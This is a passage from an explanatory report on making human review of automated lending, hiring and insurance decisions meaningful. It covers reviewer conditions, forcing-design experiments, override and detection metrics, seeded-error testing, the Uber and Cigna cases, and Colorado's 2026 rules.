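| Primary evidence | A second look at the same faulty data | Moderate |
| A first judgment before the recommendation appears | Reading the file to fit the recommendation | Several experiments, with mixed results |
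| The system's limits and uncertainty | Trust in the software where it is weakest | Weak |
| Enough time | Confirmation of unread files | Mixed |
| Written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Agreement because it is less work | One large experiment, but indirect |
| A second reviewer for grave cases | Serious harm from one person's mistake | Argument only |
| Power to halt the system | Correcting one case while the same fault harms others | Argument only |

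### Four conditions for effective oversight

Most of the list follows from an account of what a reviewer needs in order to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they have

- causal power, meaning that they can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it;
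- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

In the car loan example, the officer needs the authority to approve the loan and a payslip that shows the parental leave. He also has to be alert enough to read it, which is less likely on his two hundredth file of the day, and he must not be trying to meet a target for fast decisions. If any of these conditions isn't met, the wrongful refusal will probably stand.

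According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has the first three is morally responsible for the result. By that test, an officer who is rushed and doesn't have the payslips is not morally responsible for it.

Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not test it in an experiment. They also leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. Still, their conditions reveal a gap in the six legal regimes compared earlier, which barely address whether reviewers can stay attentive or have a reason to want the right answer.

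### Which cases, and which reviewer

An organisation first has to decide which cases a person will see, and it is unclear which rule for choosing them finds the most errors. Sterz and colleagues suggest that in hiring, a tool could set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that the reviewer has fewer cases to consider. But the tool might rely on the same faulty data as the score. If both use a CV that the software misread, the applicant's rejection may wrongly be classed as obviously fair.

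A safer rule selects cases for review in several ways. The organisation can refer cases near the cut-off, cases with a sign of bad data, such as a mismatched birth date, and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal a fault nobody anticipated.

The reviewer must be able to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which appear to give a person influence but make no difference. For example, a recruiter might be able to move an applicant from "reject" to "consider", but the hiring manager never opens the "consider" folder.

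A lack of power may also affect how people see their role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These results show how participants felt, not how well anyone caught errors, so they are only weak evidence that powerless reviewers check less.

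The best evidence on intentions comes from a European bank where officers changed applicants' data when their bonuses depended on lending. A conflict can also arise without a bonus. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores. If correcting unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot fully do both. An employer can reduce the conflict by giving the review to someone whose own results do not depend on who is hired.

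The reviewer also needs to know the work and the software. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that exposes people to the system's errors before they meet them in real cases, though they acknowledge that research on training has had inconsistent results. The job should be varied enough to hold a person's attention. They note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs on purpose to feel needed, which would raise the false override rate.

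### Evidence and a first judgment

When the reviewer opens the case, the primary evidence should be on the screen or one click away. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of job candidates, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. The Los Angeles court experiment, in which students could click through to the passage behind each answer, also supports giving reviewers the evidence. Neither experiment isolates the effect of providing the documents, but the reasoning for it is strong, because the officer who sees only three months of low income cannot find out about the parental leave.

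The reviewer should study this evidence and record a view before seeing the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this idea. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

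Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and one version also noted when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think. They had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Psychologists call such steps *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt quick acceptance.

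| Participants' results | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Made to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who used these designs still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's advice.

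The designs also made no clear difference to accuracy across all questions. The AI was wrong in a quarter of them. By a rough calculation from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing design and about 72% without one. This suggests that people who caught more bad advice also rejected more good advice. A bank would have to weigh those two effects in the same way as the detection rate and the false override rate.

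Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show that writing down a judgment works better than a 30-second delay.

Newer evidence partly confirms the result. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to repeat a misleading one. Judging first helped mostly when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation first also did worse than those who had no AI, but the two groups followed different procedures, so the AI may not explain the whole gap.

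Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which reports face-matching experiments, describes the evidence for deciding first as "preliminary" and recommends studies in other fields. In lending, the Colombian committees that made a provisional decision before seeing a score did not clearly differ in loan sizes or defaults from the committees that saw the score at the start.

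A first judgment is still worth requiring when following a wrong recommendation would do serious harm, because the experiments that found a benefit found most of it in such cases. It also adds little work if the reviewer has to read the file anyway.

Scheduling needs a different version, since a shop manager can't write a rota for 25 people by hand every week to compare with the draft. The manager could instead look at everyone's recent hours and list who needs more, who needs fewer and who has an exam, then open the draft and check it against the list.

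### The system's limits and uncertainty

Once reviewers see the recommendation, they need to know how far to trust it. Designers often add an explanation of how the software reached its answer, but this can simply make the answer more persuasive.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law school admission test questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that had influenced the recommendation.

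On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, and adding explanations brought no significant gain in the other tasks either.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes in that task, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

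*AI Watchdog* cites five later studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The Los Angeles court study suggests much the same.

A screen for the car loan could therefore give the officer something to check. Besides giving "low income" as the reason for the refusal, it could state that the income figure comes from six months of account deposits and that the model does not recognise parental leave, and it could link to the payslips. None of the experiments described here tested such specific warnings, so the case for them rests on the findings about easy checking.

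There is little evidence that general confidence figures help. Bansal and colleagues showed them to everyone who had the AI, so their study had no comparison that would isolate the figures' effect. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding confidence figures to an explanation. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, warn that some measures meant to reduce over-reliance appear to increase it, because they imply that the AI is better suited to the task than it is.

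An employer may also struggle to find out what the limits are. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at an Italian bank to develop a legal checklist for recruitment software that uses another company's language model. They found that the software's developer may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. The employer can still test the software on past applications it has received, and should tell reviewers which limits remain unknown.

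### Time and written reasons

The reviewer needs enough time to open the evidence, form a view and compare it with the recommendation. It is less clear whether time pressure makes people rely more on software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the earlier findings as ambiguous and suggests the effect may depend on the task.

Reviewers need enough time to read the file. An organisation can set a realistic minimum by timing careful reviews of ordinary cases, then use that figure to work out how many reviewers it needs. If it cannot afford that many, it should refer fewer cases rather than shorten every review.

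The reviewer should then write down the reason for the decision, whether or not the decision agrees with the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after each override may not override a recommendation when they doubt they can justify doing so.

There is good experimental evidence that effort matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. The task was much simpler than a loan decision, and the experiment did not test written reasons. The result still supports making disagreement no harder than agreement. A bank could do this by using the same form, number of clicks and time allowance for both.

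Reviewers should cite evidence from the file in their reasons, since they can type "agree with score" without opening it. A reason such as "Latest payslip shows part-time pay of €1,300; commitments would be 80% of income" shows which document settled the case. It also helps to ask reviewers for the strongest fact against their decision. An officer who confirms a refusal would then have to look for something in the applicant's favour, which makes it harder to look only for evidence that supports the refusal. Reviewers under pressure may still learn to answer this question with stock phrases too.

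### A second reviewer

A second reviewer makes most sense when a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to undo, as with a dismissal or a mortgage refusal. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches.

Adding a second reviewer can remove few additional errors. Suppose one reviewer detects 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations. If 100 of a bank's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, this reviewer reduces the errors to 88. Now suppose a colleague with the same rates independently reviews every case, and a recommendation changes if either of them objects. Together they catch 51 of the 100 errors but also change about 36 correct recommendations, so the bank pays for twice as much work and is left with 85 errors, three fewer than with one reviewer.

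The result can be much better if the two reviewers settle their disagreements by returning to the evidence, because both have looked for mistakes and a document can rule out some of the false overrides. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first one's decision. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, the detection rate stays at 30% even though two people have signed the record.

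An employer could also bring in a second reviewer whenever the first reviewer initially favours an applicant but then confirms a rejection. The first reviewer may have noticed a good reason to change their mind, or may have abandoned a correct view because of the recommendation. A colleague who has not seen the score can better judge which happened.

Sharing oversight can make each person less careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this risk in a fictional hiring process where two people are formally responsible for oversight and each might leave it to the other. The employer should therefore name who makes the final decision and state what the other person must check.

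### Stopping the system: a hiring case

Gaube and colleagues' hiring case also shows why correcting individual decisions is not enough. In it, an employer uses AI to score recorded video interviews. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a suitability score from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower the score.

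The case illustrates a framework that divides oversight into three layers. People check individual outputs in the *real-time* layer, look for faults across many outputs in the *systemic* layer, and enforce legal and contractual duties in the *compliance* layer. In each layer, the people responsible must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have a workable action available and be able to take it.

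| Layer | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Audio quality, likely transcription errors and accents that the software may handle badly | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Scores of different groups over time | Warn the others and stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are unfair | Warn the others, stop the scoring and propose solutions |

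Suppose the hiring manager notices that one woman's answers are garbled in the transcript. The manager can watch her recording and assess her without the score. But if the same fault has affected 40 other applicants, they will still be rejected unless the manager reports it and the technician or the compliance officer stops the scoring.

An employer could also let the manager suspend all pending rejections that show the same warning until a named technician decides, by the next day, whether to resume them. This would delay some emails without stopping the whole recruitment process. No experiment described here tests such a power. The argument for it is that the person who finds a fault should be able to prevent more harm while somebody investigates.

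The case covers most of the nine elements, but it does not specify whether the manager sees the score before watching the recording or how long a review should take. The manager must also fill the job quickly, which could discourage careful checks. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could miss errors when there are many applicants and little time. They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis and found it useful for planning, but they did not test whether it reduces wrong decisions.

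### The cost of slowing people down

A manager might object that these requirements make review slow and that reviewers will hate them. If a thorough review takes 14 minutes, an officer can complete only 30 in a seven-hour day. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

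The experiments partly support the objection that people dislike forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated these designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were only slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 against 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance.

The more participants trusted or preferred a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose its review screen by asking officers which one they liked could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

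Forcing designs also helped some participants more than others. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Another argument against slowing everybody down is that professionals may need it less than people in online experiments do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their work, and the studies that found bias among such experts found much less of it. The survey suggests that many other participants had little incentive to check. But this is a small number of studies on varied tasks, and a loan officer with a large pile of files may also have little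 incentive to check.

The usual reply to the objection is to reserve thorough review for serious or doubtful cases. An organisation can identify serious cases without the software, because it knows whether it is about to dismiss someone or change one shift. To identify doubtful cases, it often relies on the software's confidence. This works only if confidence is lower where the software is more likely to be wrong.

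Checking only the answers about which an AI is less confident can catch most of its mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 answers about which it was less confident. A person who checked only those 25 could have caught seven mistakes with half the work, but would have missed the eighth. The researchers had picked unambiguous reviews, however, and in real applications the mistakes may not be so concentrated among the less confident answers.

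If an organisation refers every case below a fixed confidence level to a person, the model's confidence scores must also be reliable. A model is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was poorly calibrated until they corrected it. If a recruitment tool reports 95% confidence in a group of answers that are right only 80% of the time, an employer that refers everything below 90% would not send any of them to a person, although one in five is wrong.

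Even a well-calibrated model may give a high confidence score when its data is wrong. It could correctly rate anyone with the debts in the mixed-up credit file as a poor risk, although the debts did not belong to the man being assessed. Confidence scores can therefore help an organisation choose cases for thorough review, but they cannot replace data warnings and the random sample.

### A completed review record

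In this invented case, an employer is hiring a payroll administrator. Applicants must have spent two years running a payroll for at least 50 people and be able to explain how to correct an overpayment. The software scores recorded interviews and recommends rejecting anyone who scores below 60.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Applicant | No. 417; name and video hidden |
| Why a person reviewed the case | Warning about poor audio |
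| Reviewer | Senior recruiter with payroll experience; can invite or reject; no target for speed |
| Evidence opened at 10:04 | CV and the full audio recording |
| First judgment, saved at 10:13 | Invite. CV shows payroll work from April 2023 to May 2025 (26 months). At 1:42 in the recording, she says she ran the payroll for 80 staff. At 4:20, she correctly explains how to recover an overpayment |
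| Recommendation, shown at 10:13 | Reject; score 43 |
| Main reason given by the software | Payroll too small |
| Known limit | Transcripts are less reliable when audio is poor |
| Check against the evidence | The transcript says "eight staff". The recording says "eighty" |
| Best fact for the recommendation | The CV does not state the size of the payroll |
| Decision at 10:18 | Override: invite to an interview |
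| Reason | She meets both criteria. The low score came from a transcription error. The interviewer should confirm the size of the payroll |
| Time spent | 14 minutes |
| Second reviewer | Not required, because the decision matches the first judgment and does not reject the applicant |
| Action on the system | Paused the rejections of 11 other applicants with the same audio warning; asked the technician to check their transcripts by 5 p.m. |

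If the woman had really said "eight", the recruiter would have been right to confirm the rejection, and the form would have taken just as long to complete. The reason could have read: "Recording at 1:42 confirms a payroll of eight people; the job requires 50." The best fact against rejecting her would have been her correct answer about the overpayment.

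## How can records show that review is real?

The record for applicant No. 417 is good evidence that one recruiter listened to one recording. It doesn't show how the same recruiter treated the next 300 applicants, and a reviewer who wants to save time can learn to fill in such a form convincingly. An organisation has to look at many cases together to find out whether a review step works, but the figures that are easiest to collect are also the hardest to interpret.

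### The same 2% from two different reviewers

An organisation can calculate its override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, directly from its database. Suppose two banks each process 1,000 recommendations and the loan officer at each overrides 20, so both banks have an override rate of 2%.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones the officer corrected | 18 | 2 |
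| Correct ones the officer changed | 2 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 116 |

Managers at two banks could each see that their officer changed 2% of the model's recommendations. One officer might read the files and rarely disagree because the model is excellent, while the other reads nothing and changes one recommendation in 50 at random.

A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If it falls from 6% to 2% in a year when nobody updated the software, somebody should find out why. The officers may have stopped reading, or the applicants' data may have improved.

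Setting a target for the override rate would make it useless as evidence that review is real. Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that several guidance documents, including European and British ones, warn that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A bank might respond by setting a quota for overrides. If the first bank demanded a 5% override rate, its officer would have to change 50 recommendations when only 20 were wrong, so even an officer who caught all 20 errors would make 30 bad changes. Officers would probably meet the quota with harmless changes, such as lending €9,900 instead of €10,000. Green argues that if nobody would trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

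### Time, agreement and a second reading

The time spent on a case can show that no review took place, but can't prove that the officer did one. Nobody can read three payslips in two seconds, but an officer whose file was open for ten minutes may have been away from the desk. Average times can also hide very short reviews. An officer who spends 12 minutes on each of 10 files and five seconds on each of the other 90 averages about 77 seconds, the same as a colleague who spends 77 seconds on every file. A bank should therefore look at the whole spread of times, and at which documents the officer opened.

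Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. Two officers who each override 2% of cases at random will agree on about 96% of them, because both confirm nearly everything. Two careful officers might override the same 15 cases in 1,000 and five others each, which gives 99% agreement. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

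Kappa is about 0 for the random pair and 0.74 for the careful pair. But two officers can also agree because they share a prejudice or trust the same faulty score.

*Blind re-review* is more useful. An experienced officer decides a sample of finished cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Suppose a bank has 20 overrides and 980 confirmations. The officer re-reviews all 20 overrides and a random 100 of the confirmations, and finds that 12 of the overrides were right and 8 of the confirmations were wrong. If 8% of all confirmations were wrong, reviewers missed about 78 errors and caught 12, a detection rate of about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 23%.

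A second officer who rereads confirmed recommendations can find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Because the cases are real, the bank can still offer a loan to an applicant it wrongly refused. But the method assumes that the second officer is right, and if a payslip marked "parental leave" never reached the file, both officers will miss it. When the software is rarely wrong, 100 confirmed recommendations may contain only one or two errors, too few to estimate reliably how often reviewers miss them.

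### Fifty planted errors

Seeded cases avoid the need to trust a second officer's judgement. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate is 30%, but another 50 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate *p* from *n* cases, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

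where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 50, this gives 0.314 ± 0.123, or about 19% to 44%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The bank can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but not whether they catch one in five or two in five. If they caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to 24% to 37%.

Fifty cases are far too few to judge individual officers. If ten officers get five each, an officer who normally catches 30% of errors has a one-in-six chance of missing all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 17%). A manager who disciplined officers for missing all five would often be punishing them for bad luck.

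The result also depends on which errors the bank plants. Suppose 25 of the cases have a mismatched birth date, and reviewers catch 14 of them. The other 25 have a misleading spell of parental leave, and reviewers catch one. The overall rate is still 30%, but it is 56% for the first kind of error and 4% for the second. If most of the software's real mistakes resemble the second kind, the 30% rate greatly overstates the share that reviewers catch.

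The bank should also plant cases with correct recommendations. An officer who changes 30% of all files at random will catch about 30% of the seeded errors, so an override quota would raise the detection rate without making anyone more careful. The bank can use the correct cases to measure the false override rate, which it needs to tell whether review reduces errors.

Officers should know that the bank plants cases, but not which ones they are. If every invented applicant opened an account on the same day, officers will soon spot them. Planting too many could also make officers more alert than usual. Planting 50 errors among 5,000 ordinary files over a few months avoids most of this problem.

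### Keeping the test away from real people

A bank should never create a seeded case by changing a live applicant's recommendation, because an officer who missed the error would refuse someone who qualified. It can instead invent an applicant, or alter a closed file after replacing the details that identify the person. The system must then block any payout, refusal letter or credit bureau search, and keep the case out of the next model's training data.

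In hiring, the employer has to remove an invented candidate from the shortlist and move the next person up before anyone sends invitations, so that the test doesn't take one of the 25 places from a real applicant. Rotas are harder to test this way because a shop manager would notice an invented worker among 25 staff. The employer could give the manager an old rota with a planted problem, such as a worker's fifth short week, but the manager would know it was a test and would probably look harder than usual.

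Even a well-isolated test affects applicants slightly. Fifty cases at ten minutes each take more than eight hours, during which real files wait.

### Overrides for different groups

Green recommends that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities. He cites evidence that American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

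A lender can similarly compare how often officers overturn the software's recommended refusals in different groups, but equal rates do not prove equal treatment. Suppose officers overturn 40 of 1,000 refusals in each of two ethnic groups, all of them correctly. If 50 refusals in the first group were wrong and 100 in the second, the officers corrected 80% of the errors in the first group and 40% in the second. Unequal rates can be fair, for instance if credit bureaus mix up files more often in one group. To find out whether officers treat the groups equally, the lender would have to conduct a blind re-review of a sample from each group.

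### Uber's fraud team

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Two were about access to data (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*). The third concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, accusing them of fraud.

Uber said that software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the lower court accepted this explanation as evidence of meaningful human intervention. As described, the review step is better than most because it has two reviewers, written protocols and the power to clear a driver.

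The appeal court wanted evidence of what the team actually did. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, says that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had decided after a conversation. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's summary, the court therefore held that three of the four decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22. Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing his account, and for him the court accepted that a person had really intervened. (WageIndicator's last paragraph gives the opposite result, but BDK Advokati and Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, both report that the drivers won on this point.)

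The court found only that Uber had failed to show that its staff looked at the three files, not that they never did. It might have helped if Uber had provided a count of the flagged drivers the team had cleared, with the facts behind each decision. Uber's written procedure could not replace that record, because two employees can follow a protocol and still agree with the software every time.

The court also decided that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic applies only to solely automated decisions. A company whose records convince a court that its review is meaningful can therefore avoid the duty to provide that information as well. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this decision, arguing that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view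 in 2020.

In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information they were owed, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Uber cited trade secrets and still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Uber had no figures to support its procedure. At Cigna, a large American health insurer, the company's own figures cast doubt on whether its review was real. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

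At Cigna, an algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that the insurer didn't consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor could then reject those claims without opening the patients' files. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's, repeats a former Cigna doctor's statement that "we literally click and submit" and that 50 claims took ten seconds. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes the finding that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even if he had spent 150 hours that month only on those claims, he would have averaged nine seconds on each.

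These times are strong evidence that the doctors did not consider individual patients. They don't show how many denials were wrong, because the algorithm may have been right about many of the mismatches.

Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify the codes that describe a patient's treatment, according to The Hospitalist. But ProPublica reports that the system labelled treatments "not medically necessary", which is a medical judgement, and Becker's reports that many states require medical directors to review patient files. A doctor might have little to add if the task were only to compare two codes, but 1.2 seconds was not enough time to make a medical judgement.

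Two members of Cigna's health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that Cigna broke state insurance rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. That standard covers how Cigna reviewed the claims, so showing that a high proportion of its denials were correct might not be a full defence.

Members of Congress used a different measure in a letter to Cigna, also reported by ProPublica, noting that about 80% of one group of the company's denials were overturned. Those denials were refusals to approve treatment in advance, so the members could only suggest that the figure might also be informative about the system that took 1.2 seconds per claim.

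### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms and concluded that requiring human review encourages this kind of failure. He argues that most evidence suggests people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, but that their presence makes a faulty tool seem safe to adopt.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

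Human review can also shift blame from the people who chose a tool to the staff who use it. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because their decisions put the software into use.

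He proposes that an agency should have to prove that its oversight works before relying on it. The agency would first justify using the algorithm at all, then test whether people can oversee it, starting with members of the public in a laboratory and moving on to the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm was put into use, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers afterwards.

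Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is probably too broad. The law students who checked debt claims in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. If reviewers do well at some tasks and badly at others, that is another reason to test them on the task they will actually do. A bank could run seeded cases before it launches its software. It has no electorate to approve the results, but it could give them to its board and its regulator.

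### Who should answer for a wrong decision?

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) and describes people who absorb the blame when a system fails. Elish compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but they protect the technology's reputation instead of a driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full.

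Elish expects operators to take the blame mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, and not in every case. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for example, investigators blamed the software rather than the technicians. Her argument applies less directly to lending, because a wrongly refused car loan will not make the news, but a bank's internal inquiry could still wrongly blame the reviewer.

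There is still a good case for keeping a person answerable for each decision. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can be held responsible for it. A credit refusal may involve a credit bureau, a software developer and the manager who set the cut-off. If no named person has to give a reason for the refusal, each can blame the others. Having to give reasons may also make people more careful. Concern for their reputations may have had this effect on the Colombian loan committees.

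Being answerable for a decision means having to explain it and help put it right, but it doesn't mean taking all the blame. Green would not excuse operators completely. He would judge them by whether the organisation should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably have done the oversight it expected of them.

In the car loan case, the officer should have to explain why he ignored a payslip that was on his screen. But if the bank gave him only 90 seconds for the review and no payslips, its head of lending should have to explain why. The bank's records would therefore need to show the officer's name on the decision, and the head of lending's name on the workload, the choice of software and the latest detection rate.

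## What must an appeal offer after the decision?

An appeal process can correct a mistake only if the affected person files an appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and 60% of those appeals succeed. The bank corrects 30 refusals and leaves 970 in place. A reviewer who caught 30% of the wrong refusals before the letters went out would have corrected 300. Half of the people refused would have to appeal for appeals to match that.

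Many people will not appeal a wrong decision, because they don't know it was wrong or cannot wait for an appeal to finish. Those who do appeal are probably more confident and better informed. Suppose 500 people are wrongly refused in each of two groups, and 8% of them appeal in one group and 2% in the other. If 60% of appeals succeed, 24 people in the first group and 6 in the second will have their decisions corrected.

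Lenders and employers don't seem to publish how often people appeal or win, so the nearest figures come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed about 12% of the treatment requests private Medicare plans denied in 2023, and that about 82% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. Appeals therefore changed just under 10% of the denials. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 82% doesn't mean that most of the other denials were wrong. Unlike refused borrowers, patients may also have a doctor to help them.

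### Colorado's rules, from draft to adoption

Colorado's 2026 act, whose definition of meaningful human review appeared earlier, gives people the right to request such a review after an adverse outcome. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft of the detailed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, on August 11, 2026. The draft is unusually specific about how an appeal should work.

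The department revised the draft on October 6, after more than sixty comments, and held a hearing on October 26. It adopted the rules on November 19, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They become final 20 days after publication, but the attorney general must first issue a formal opinion on them. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) adds that xAI, the company challenging the act, has 28 days from adoption to ask a court to block it. The attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The August wording is therefore a guide to what an appeal could include, and parts of it have already changed.

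The right covers decisions that a person has confirmed, as long as software materially influenced them. Under the October draft, the state would presume that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the outcome matched it. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), a company could rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence.

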